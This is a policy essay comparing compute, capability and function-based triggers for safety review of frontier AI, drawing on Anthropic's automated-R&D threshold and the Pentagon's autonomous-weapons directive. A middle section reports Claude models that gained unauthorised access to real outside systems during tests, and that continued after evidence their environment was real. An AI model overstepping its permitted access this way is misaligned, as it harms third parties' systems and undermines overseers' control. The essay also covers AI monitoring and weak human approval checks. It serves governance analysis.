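Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

This capability threshold is unusual because it depends on how fast a company's models are improving rather than on what any one model can do. Directive 3000.09 has no similar threshold.

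Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations from its policy in October 2024, saying that they could miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often. The policy doesn't list tests with pass marks, so Anthropic's experts now have to argue from whatever evidence is available.

For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release in September 2026. Most of the evidence came from the developer, Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including one in which the model had to carry out open-ended research and write it up.

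Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report covering its publicly released models and certain internal ones. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. If a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish comments. This is the closest the policy comes to a compulsory special review, but unlike the Pentagon's three officials, the outside reviewer cannot refuse approval.

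For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's planned safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass it, and protection against theft of the model. Meeting the threshold does not guarantee that these safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the blocking software, a gap it had not noticed at the time.

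For automated R&D, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether its models have acquired dangerous goals. Another goal was to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that works better than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached that goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of schedule, in a comparison limited to its biological weapons filters.

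Alongside these plans, the policy sets out stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy in force until February 2026 tied each capability level to required safeguards, with a commitment to pause if they were not ready. Semafor described this rule as a "binary trigger" and reported that Anthropic gave it up partly because competitors would carry on regardless. The current thresholds call for analysis, disclosure and planned safeguards, but crossing one does not by itself stop development.

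### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks differ

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Anthropic has four thresholds, none of them specifically for cyberattacks. A model that was excellent at breaking into computers but ordinary in every other way could therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic.

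OpenAI gives most of its categories two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. This structure is closer to the Pentagon's pair of gates than anything in Anthropic's current policy. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching a critical level. Once a model has reached one, the company requires a documented safety argument before general release.

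The companies also set different thresholds for automated research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is for a generation's worth of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number. So a company whose progress had doubled because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far from OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it met Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on what counts as substantial.

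### How Anthropic met its threshold in November 2026

#### A near miss in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. It still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but less confidently than before, because the models had come close to the maximum score on the best task-based tests. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend was continuing.

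After reading the unredacted version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and that the public text understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

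METR's larger study showed that progress can't be measured to two decimal places, so a result of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is not a clear fail.

#### METR's measurements

METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The public part of its argument relies largely on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

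Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the index alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

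Outsiders who rely on released models have even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at the first Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added models Anthropic was using internally.

The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. If factors other than AI caused much of the 2025 speed-up, that faster pace could belong in the baseline, and the company would have to improve even faster to double it.

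Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

#### The filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company told investors about the risks of the business, including the risk that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner compared the successive versions:

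- On 2 November, Anthropic added that it had in fact failed to notice such an acceleration in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Observation of its current models was not the basis.

In its 9 November safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the judgment uncertain. The two documents are compatible because one assesses a single model and the other assesses the direction of the company's research. A forecast is enough to meet the threshold under the phrase "observe or expect".

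Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had disclosed the finding, one of the most important its safety framework can produce, by changing a paragraph about investment risk.

#### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already met the policy's conditions by observation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared those conditions with METR's findings that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it stayed fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

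Cotra also explained why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. In the policy's example, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that algorithms would have to improve at two to three times the normal pace.

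To double or triple the pace of discovery, researchers must work more than two or three times as fast, because they also need computers to test their ideas, and the supply of computers doesn't grow just because people think faster. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power contribute equally to discoveries, so the pace rises with the square root of labour, and researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double or triple it. She raises the figure to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone is moving quickly. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff are close to hers, at around twelve. Her model is rough, though, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

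Anthropic warns in its policy against confusing productive researchers with fast progress, a distinction that matters for anyone measuring progress from inside an AI company. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues dispute this. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling output would still fall well short of the threshold.

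#### After the announcement

Anthropic said in the 10 November filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed principles for legislation. The timing suggests that the pause was connected to the threshold, but Anthropic's leaders chose to pause, as the policy did not make it automatic.

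### Acting on a forecast

The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act early. A benchmark trend shows faster research only after it has produced better models, and by then the company may be well into the next round. Skilled forecasters can also be slow to see it. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If safeguards take months to build, a company that waits for proof could finish them too late.

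The Pentagon's first gate has the same advantage, since it comes before anyone has seen the weapon in combat. But officials there rely on the designers' intention to build a weapon that selects its own targets, and that intention can be written down and checked against the drawings. Anthropic relied on a prediction about unfinished models. Zinner observes that the filing doesn't identify the models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it had seen.

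A trigger based on expectations also gives the company a good deal of discretion. In this case, Anthropic used that discretion cautiously, declaring the threshold met before its own assessment of a current model required it. A less cautious company could delay a finding by expecting less capable models. An outside body with access to the forecasts would make that harder, which is a reason to value METR's work even in redacted form.

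### The argument over capability

Capability thresholds are attractive because they are based on what people fear a model could do. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. A capability threshold covers small, efficient models that fall below a compute threshold and exempts large models that turn out to be harmless. It also helps determine which safeguards to use, because a model that is good at biology needs different ones from a model that is good at AI research.

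Capability-triggered review depends on being able to tell when a model has the capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is that models outgrow their tests. If, for illustration, the length of task they can complete doubled every six months, new tasks four times as long as the current limit would be within reach in a year. Tests also take time to design, and people have to attempt them first to establish how difficult they are.

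When evaluators lack good tests, they turn to weaker evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how its staff used a model. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated R&D, and criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. A shortage of good tests can also lead evaluators to make the dangerous mistake of underestimating a model, since it may be able to do something that nobody has yet thought to test.

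The definitions are unstable. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised this threshold again in April and July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI is making progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. It took effect a week before the date on which METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and that difficulty is enough to explain the revisions without suspecting another motive. Still, Anthropic writes the threshold, supplies most of the evidence and decides whether it has been met, which gives it much more control over the outcome than a weapons programme has over the Pentagon's definitions.

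Compute and capability thresholds are more useful together than either is alone. A compute threshold can identify, before training, which developers must prepare to test their models, and the test results can then determine which safeguards each model needs. European law already takes a similar approach, since it uses a compute figure to make a presumption about capability and allows later evidence to overturn it.

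Weapon autonomy shares some strengths with each, and it has aged better than either.

| | Training compute | Model capability | Weapon autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fact is known | Roughly before training starts, and precisely when it ends | Mostly after training, sometimes only after release; forecasts come earlier but are uncertain | At the design stage, before formal development |
| Who determines it | The developer, from records that an auditor could check | The developer, sometimes with outside testers who depend on it for access | The military programme office, which can consult a Pentagon working group |
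| How closely it tracks harm | Loosely, because efficiency and training data also matter | More closely, though harm also depends on users and safeguards | Loosely, because it shows whether a person chooses the target but not how often the choice is wrong |
| How fast it goes out of date | Within a few years, as training becomes more efficient | Quickly, because models outgrow the tests; Anthropic also revised one threshold twice between April and July 2026 | Slowly; the basic definition changed little between 2012 and 2023 |

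## Whether a general-purpose model has a function that can trigger review

Developers must deliberately design a munition to select its own targets, giving it a sensor, a program that recognises targets such as tanks, and a link from that program to the steering. A general-purpose model's abilities, however, emerge largely in training, and customers later find uses that the developers' tests missed.

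The Department of Defense directive is written for software built for a specific purpose. One of its AI principles requires "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing inside those uses. A tank recogniser can meet that requirement, but a general-purpose model that can both write speeches and repair databases can't until someone limits it to a specific use.

A general-purpose model's abilities include everything it could do in the right circumstances. Its function is narrower and depends on its tools, its permissions, and the point at which a person must approve its actions. For example, a model may be able to write a program that deletes files, but it cannot delete any if it can only display text on a screen.

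Whether a weapon is autonomous can also depend partly on how people use it. Just Security describes a dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, whose maker says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. After reports that Libyan government forces had used it without a data link, some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which the maker disputes. Both sides are describing the same aircraft, but they disagree about how it was used.

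But the Pentagon controls a weapon's requirements, doctrine and training, so it makes most of these choices itself. With AI, one company may train the model, another may build a product around it, and a customer may then give that product passwords, perhaps without the first company ever finding out.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose that a firm running the payroll for a few hundred small employers uses the same model in three ways.

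- **Chat assistant.** An engineer pastes in an error message and the model suggests a fix. The engineer decides whether to try it and types the commands.
- **Approved coding agent.** The model works directly in the firm's files and proposes commands. Each one appears on the engineer's screen and runs only after a click.
- **Unsupervised agent.** The model has live credentials, meaning working passwords for the real payroll database and the bank connection. It runs overnight, corrects the errors it finds and sends the payments. The engineer reads a log in the morning.

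A trigger copied from the directive might require a review of any AI system that, once started, can choose and carry out actions on live systems without further approval from a person. It would clearly cover the overnight agent and would exclude the chat assistant, which carries out no actions. The coding agent resembles a semi-autonomous weapon because a person decides on every action.

That comparison fails because the Pentagon exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if it has no intended autonomous mode, and coding agents often have one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Under the Pentagon's rule, a product like that would need a review even at a firm where every engineer approves every command.

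If regulators applied the same rule to the model itself, they would also cover the chat assistant, because the same model powers both the assistant and the agent that runs payroll at night. Almost any capable model can power an unsupervised agent, so a functional trigger attached to models would no longer distinguish one model from another.

A trigger applied to deployments distinguishes well between those that need review and those that don't, but there are far too many deployments to review. Three senior officials might be able to consider a few weapons a year, but not every firm that gives an AI agent a password.

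Reviewing the product is a sensible compromise. A company that sells an agent decides before release which modes it has, which tools it can use and what limits apply. Regulators could review the product in its most autonomous mode and put a separate duty on customers who connect it to something unusually dangerous, such as a chemical plant. Some firms would avoid the product review by downloading a model and writing their own agent, so the rule would have to treat them as the agent's maker.

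In The Cipher Brief, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, applies the weapons analogy to each individual use of a model. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* names Directive 3000.09 as the benchmark for frontier models in defence. It proposes that the Pentagon and the developers score each model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and accredit it only for that use, rather than certify it as safe for government use in general. Under this proposal, general models might coordinate the work, but narrower software tested for the task should carry it out.

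This approach borrows more from the directive's testing rules than from its trigger. It concerns military use, where one department can list its own missions, and offers no way to choose among millions of civilian deployments. It is still a practical answer for general models, because it replaces "is this model safe?" with a question a tester could settle.

### Grading the autonomy of an agent

Most products fall between the approved coding agent and the overnight one, so a regulator would need a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys such scales and distinguishes three approaches, which grade an agent by its task performance, its own role or the role left to its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role.

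| Level | The user's role | When the user takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Throughout; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Throughout; both plan and do the work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | At intervals, to give advice and preferences; the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
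| 5 | Observer | Never, apart from reading logs and using an emergency off switch |

To show that autonomy can change while ability stays fixed, Feng and colleagues imagine one model with one set of tools handling the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at Level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. The difference is a design decision. This supports the case for a functional trigger, because designers can record such decisions before release.

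The payroll firm's chat assistant is at Level 1 and its overnight agent is at Level 5. The approved coding agent belongs below Level 4. Although Level 4 is labeled "approver", an agent at that level asks for approval only in exceptional cases.

A high level of autonomy does not by itself make an agent dangerous. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. They therefore separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean roughly how much an agent can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, if the payroll agent sends a salary to the wrong account, an engineer's prior approval does not make the money easier to recover.

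*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents separately for autonomy and efficacy, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Efficacy depends on both how much an agent can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it can handle physical objects. The same model can get very different grades with different tools.

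None of the three environments on that scale fits the overnight payroll agent, because it moves real money without a person in between and without touching a physical object. A regulator who adopted the scale would have to add a category for live computer systems, where many agents now work.

Regulators would also have to choose the level at which review becomes compulsory. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme companies can use to sort their own agents by risk, already adopts Feng's five levels and sets stricter controls at the higher ones. Requiring review only at Level 5 would be a mistake. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that fails at a task by itself but succeeds once its user gives a simple approval, and its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

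An alternative proposal is for an outside body to test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. To find that level, evaluators would first run the agent without human help, then add help step by step until it succeeded. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. This is stricter than grading the model once, but it follows from the idea that a model's function depends on its tools.

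### The European list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act already has a trigger based on purpose, separate from its compute threshold for general-purpose models. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Another rule covers AI in certain regulated products. A listed system may be sold if it meets requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for listed systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

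The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how to apply the list. The draft, which is not binding, would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. A customer who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

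So a general system's function is, in effect, everything its provider has not convincingly ruled out. This approach is blunt and could cover ordinary chatbots whose makers never thought about border control. But it makes the company that profits from keeping the system general responsible for narrowing it.

The Pentagon's directive exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator selects every target, but the European Commission says human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use belongs on the AI Act's high-risk list. Human involvement can help a provider show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may qualify it for an exemption. Simply adding a person to the process isn't enough, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

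The two approaches would therefore cover different systems at the payroll firm. If the chat assistant ranked job applicants for the firm's clients, the European list would cover it even if a manager made every hiring decision. The list probably wouldn't cover the overnight agent, because correcting payroll records is not one of the listed uses. A trigger based on autonomy would cover the overnight agent but not the chat assistant.

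### When the intended use was wrong

Both the directive and the European list rely on what somebody intends a system to do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the intended use was a poor guide to what its Claude models did. During cybersecurity tests, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside company had built the tests as simulated exercises, and the models were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a configuration error.

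Asked on a form whether these systems would act on outside computers, the designers would have truthfully answered "no", because they had planned a sealed exercise. A trigger based on intended use would therefore have missed all four cases, but checking the actual network connection might have caught them.

The testers also could not rely on the models to identify whether their environment was real. One model identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Another stopped after identifying its environment as real, but it continued in most reruns. Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the environment as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. In reruns with stronger hints, the model still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Describing the intended setting in an instruction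 is evidently a weak substitute for a technical barrier.

Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious or worse. However, an earlier search of roughly 141,000 test runs had missed one of the four incidents, so Anthropic did not have a reliable record of which tests had been online. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and says it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release audits.

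Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A trigger based on declared access would have triggered a review.

All of this happened during testing, which the directive does not count as fielding. That exception is workable for weapons because the Pentagon tests them on fenced ranges surrounded by empty land. A test of an AI agent needs equivalent containment, and someone has to verify that it works before the test begins. Otherwise, by the time of a review held just before release, the agent will already have had a chance to do harm.

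*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), published before the incidents, argues that governance of military systems should rest on how they behave and "not just how they are categorized or intended to function". It also criticises the directive for leaving unclear how its principles apply to modern, adaptive AI. The incidents support the argument, but regulators can observe a system's behaviour only once it is running, so they would still need another way to choose which systems to examine beforehand.

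### Three candidate triggers

A functional trigger for AI might apply to agents that act without a person's approval, execute code outside a sealed workspace, or automate AI research. An ideal trigger would be knowable before training, hard to disguise, closely linked to harm, and stable when the developer updates the system. These AI candidates meet the criteria less well than weapon autonomy, which does fairly well on all of them except the link to harm, where it does poorly.

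| Candidate | Knowable before training | Hard to disguise | Linked to harm | Stable under updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | No, but the product's designers know before release | No; a button that nobody reads looks like approval | Loosely | No; one setting can change it |
| Executing code outside a sealed workspace | No, but whoever grants the access knows | Fairly; accounts and network traffic leave records | More closely, though dangerous advice is outside it | Fairly; each new connection is a separate event |
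| Automating AI research | Partly; a developer can plan to use its models this way | No; the work is internal and resembles ordinary engineering | Indirectly, but the harm could be very large | Poorly; the automated share grows by degrees |

A general-purpose model's functions aren't really known before training, so AI has no good function-based equivalent of the Pentagon's first gate. A compute threshold can trigger notice at that stage. A functional trigger becomes useful later, when someone turns the model into a product or gives it access to something.

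A user's approval of each action is the most obvious candidate for a function that could trigger review, and probably the least stable. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated system checks each action in place of the user. Many agents presumably stopped waiting for a person's approval that week, although nobody had retrained a model.

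Outside access looks like the best of the three. It would cover the payroll firm's overnight agent, and also the approved coding agent if that agent's commands reached the live database. It depends on credentials and connections, which an auditor can inspect, and the testing incidents would have met it in practice, though not on paper. It would also cover a lot of routine work, such as an agent updating a shop's opening hours online, so regulators would need exemptions like those in the directive. An agent that could change only a test copy of a database, for example, might be exempt.

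The research trigger would apply to a developer that lets agents design and run experiments on new models without a person choosing each experiment, but not to any of the payroll deployments. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the pace of progress, while this trigger would depend on the agents' job, which the company knows sooner. But a program that speeds up training could count as research or as routine maintenance, and a company that wanted to avoid review could easily call it maintenance.

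### What the human check is worth

The argument for using function as the trigger is that it marks the point where a human check disappears. A person who approves each payment can catch the payroll agent's mistake before any money moves. Without that approval, one mistake could lead to several hundred wrong transfers within hours. Feng and colleagues note that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes regulating agents based on the extent of their autonomous operations.

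But plenty of unsupervised automation is harmless, and some supervised work is dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the activity may have been simulated, so they are imprecise, but their ordering is plausible.

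The more serious gap is that a trigger based on autonomous action would not cover advice. If a chat assistant explained to a novice how to make a biological weapon, the novice would carry out every step, so the trigger would never apply. A targeting officer is supposed to supply judgment that the weapon lacks, but human control offers no such protection when the person intends to do harm. Only a capability threshold or a rule about the subject matter would cover this case.

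The human check may also be weak. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

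The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real engineer would. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agents run longer. Even so, the gap is very large. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people stop paying attention when they have to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that auto mode still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

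On this evidence, a trigger based on human approval could require review of the safer mode and exempt the more dangerous one. It would also give developers a reason to keep approval prompts that users accept without thinking.

People do seem to pay attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They behave rather like the sailor who watches the Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, rather than require a person to approve every action.

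Like the directive, an AI rule could class an agent as autonomous whenever it can act without approval, then exempt agents under that kind of supervision in limited settings. To check whether the supervision was real, a regulator could plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and count how many the supervisors stop. But someone would then have to set a passing score, and the trigger would depend partly on measured performance, which a functional trigger was meant to avoid.

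## How developers can stay under a threshold

A developer that wants to avoid a review has three different options, though critics tend to call them all gaming. It can redesign the product so that the trigger really doesn't apply, describe the same product differently, or get the threshold changed, which is easiest for an organisation that writes its own rules.

Redesign isn't always a bad result. If an arms maker adds a real decision by an operator to avoid the Pentagon's senior review, the weapon loses the feature that worried the policy's drafters. Relabelling a weapon leaves it just as dangerous, and the reviewers never hear of it. Changing the threshold may be an honest correction of a bad rule, so outsiders have to judge the change by its timing and the reasons for it.

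### The words that keep a weapon out of review

The two main definitions in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive can overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. Suppose the Army buys a munition whose software can hunt for tanks by itself, and issues it with a manual telling soldiers to select each tank themselves. The munition arguably fits both definitions, but it escapes the senior review as long as hunting by itself isn't an intended mode.

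Testing for intended use does constrain commanders somewhat, since one who received this munition as semi-autonomous couldn't simply let it find and attack targets on its own. But the military service that wants the weapon also writes its manual and can change it. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported that weapons designed to wait for human approval would need only minor modifications to act without it.

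The phrase "specific target group" also gives developers room to stay under the threshold. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, gives two very different examples. The first is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition picks its own vehicle within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. The Pentagon considers the bomb semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The second is the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile that could search 62 square miles for anything matching its library of targets. Work classes it as autonomous.

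The missile's search area was about 2,300 times as large as the bomb's. Somewhere between those two sizes, the area becomes too large for the targets in it to count as a group, but the directive gives no figure for the size of the area, the number of vehicles or the age of the sighting.

The operator's selection can also be a formality. For example, software might study drone video, mark twelve vehicles as hostile and rank them, and an officer might then press "confirm" twelve times in a minute. Because the officer selected every target, the munitions fired at them count as semi-autonomous. The directive doesn't cover the software that recommended the targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this gap to a flawed presumption that such software leaves the human role intact.

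A developer could therefore avoid review by splitting one autonomous weapon into an advisory program and a simple munition, with a hurried officer acting on the program's advice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House subcommittee's proposal to also cover software for target development and "engagement recommendation", which would close much of that gap.

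A working paper from the think tank CNAS (2015) treats the launching platform, the sensors and the targeting process as parts of the weapon system, along with the munition. This is technically sound, since a missile is useless without them. But whether a weapon counts as autonomous can then depend on where the boundary of the system is drawn. A missile considered alone may choose its target, but if the bomber and its crew are part of the system, then a person in the system chose it.

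### The services classify their own weapons

The Pentagon lets the organisations that want an autonomous weapon decide whether it needs senior approval. Under the directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", so the three senior officials see a weapon only after someone in the organisation has decided that it needs approval. The Pentagon's working group advises only when asked, and its advice is not binding.

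An investigator could later use the written record that should accompany each exemption to find out who claimed the exemption and on what grounds. But the directive doesn't name anyone who must read or approve the record, and it doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department won't discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't learn whether a given weapon passed the review, failed it or never entered it.

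A programme manager has good reason to prefer an exemption. In 2022 CSIS described developers' choice as either an "incredibly rigorous" senior review or a qualifying exemption. A manager with a deadline and an ambiguous definition could honestly conclude that the weapon is semi-autonomous. A practical argument for self-classification is that the programme's engineers understand the software better than a central office would.

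### A missile that finds its own ship

The best-known dispute about a label concerns the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin builds for the US Navy and Air Force. DARPA (2013), the Pentagon's research agency, announced the prototype's first launch and described the project as an "autonomous, precision-guided" missile. The agency's later programme page, *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*, uses "semi-autonomous" instead. The change is weak evidence of relabelling, because engineers often call anything that steers itself autonomous, and a press announcement does not classify a weapon under the directive.

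In *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) reported on a test off California in which a bomber's crew guided the missile for the first half of its flight. The missile then lost contact with them by design, chose among three ships and hit an unmanned freighter.

Gubrud (2015), who argues for a treaty limiting such weapons, asked officials in December 2013 whether the missile was autonomous and would therefore need the senior review, but they did not answer. Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous under the 2012 version of the directive.

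Work explains the reasoning behind that kind of classification. A person chooses the target or group of targets before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses after a person activates it. The Navy's description, NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, is consistent with this account, since the guidance software uses "less-precise" information about a target to pinpoint a specific one. On this reading, the crew decides which ship to attack and the missile locates it.

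Gubrud objects that the missile never has access to "the ship the crew chose". Its computers calculate how well sensor readings match stored data. The designers have to set the passing score below certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. The missile attacks whatever scores high enough, which may be the chosen warship, another vessel or a decoy. He also complains that almost any hunting machine could qualify as semi-autonomous if the human only has to name a target.

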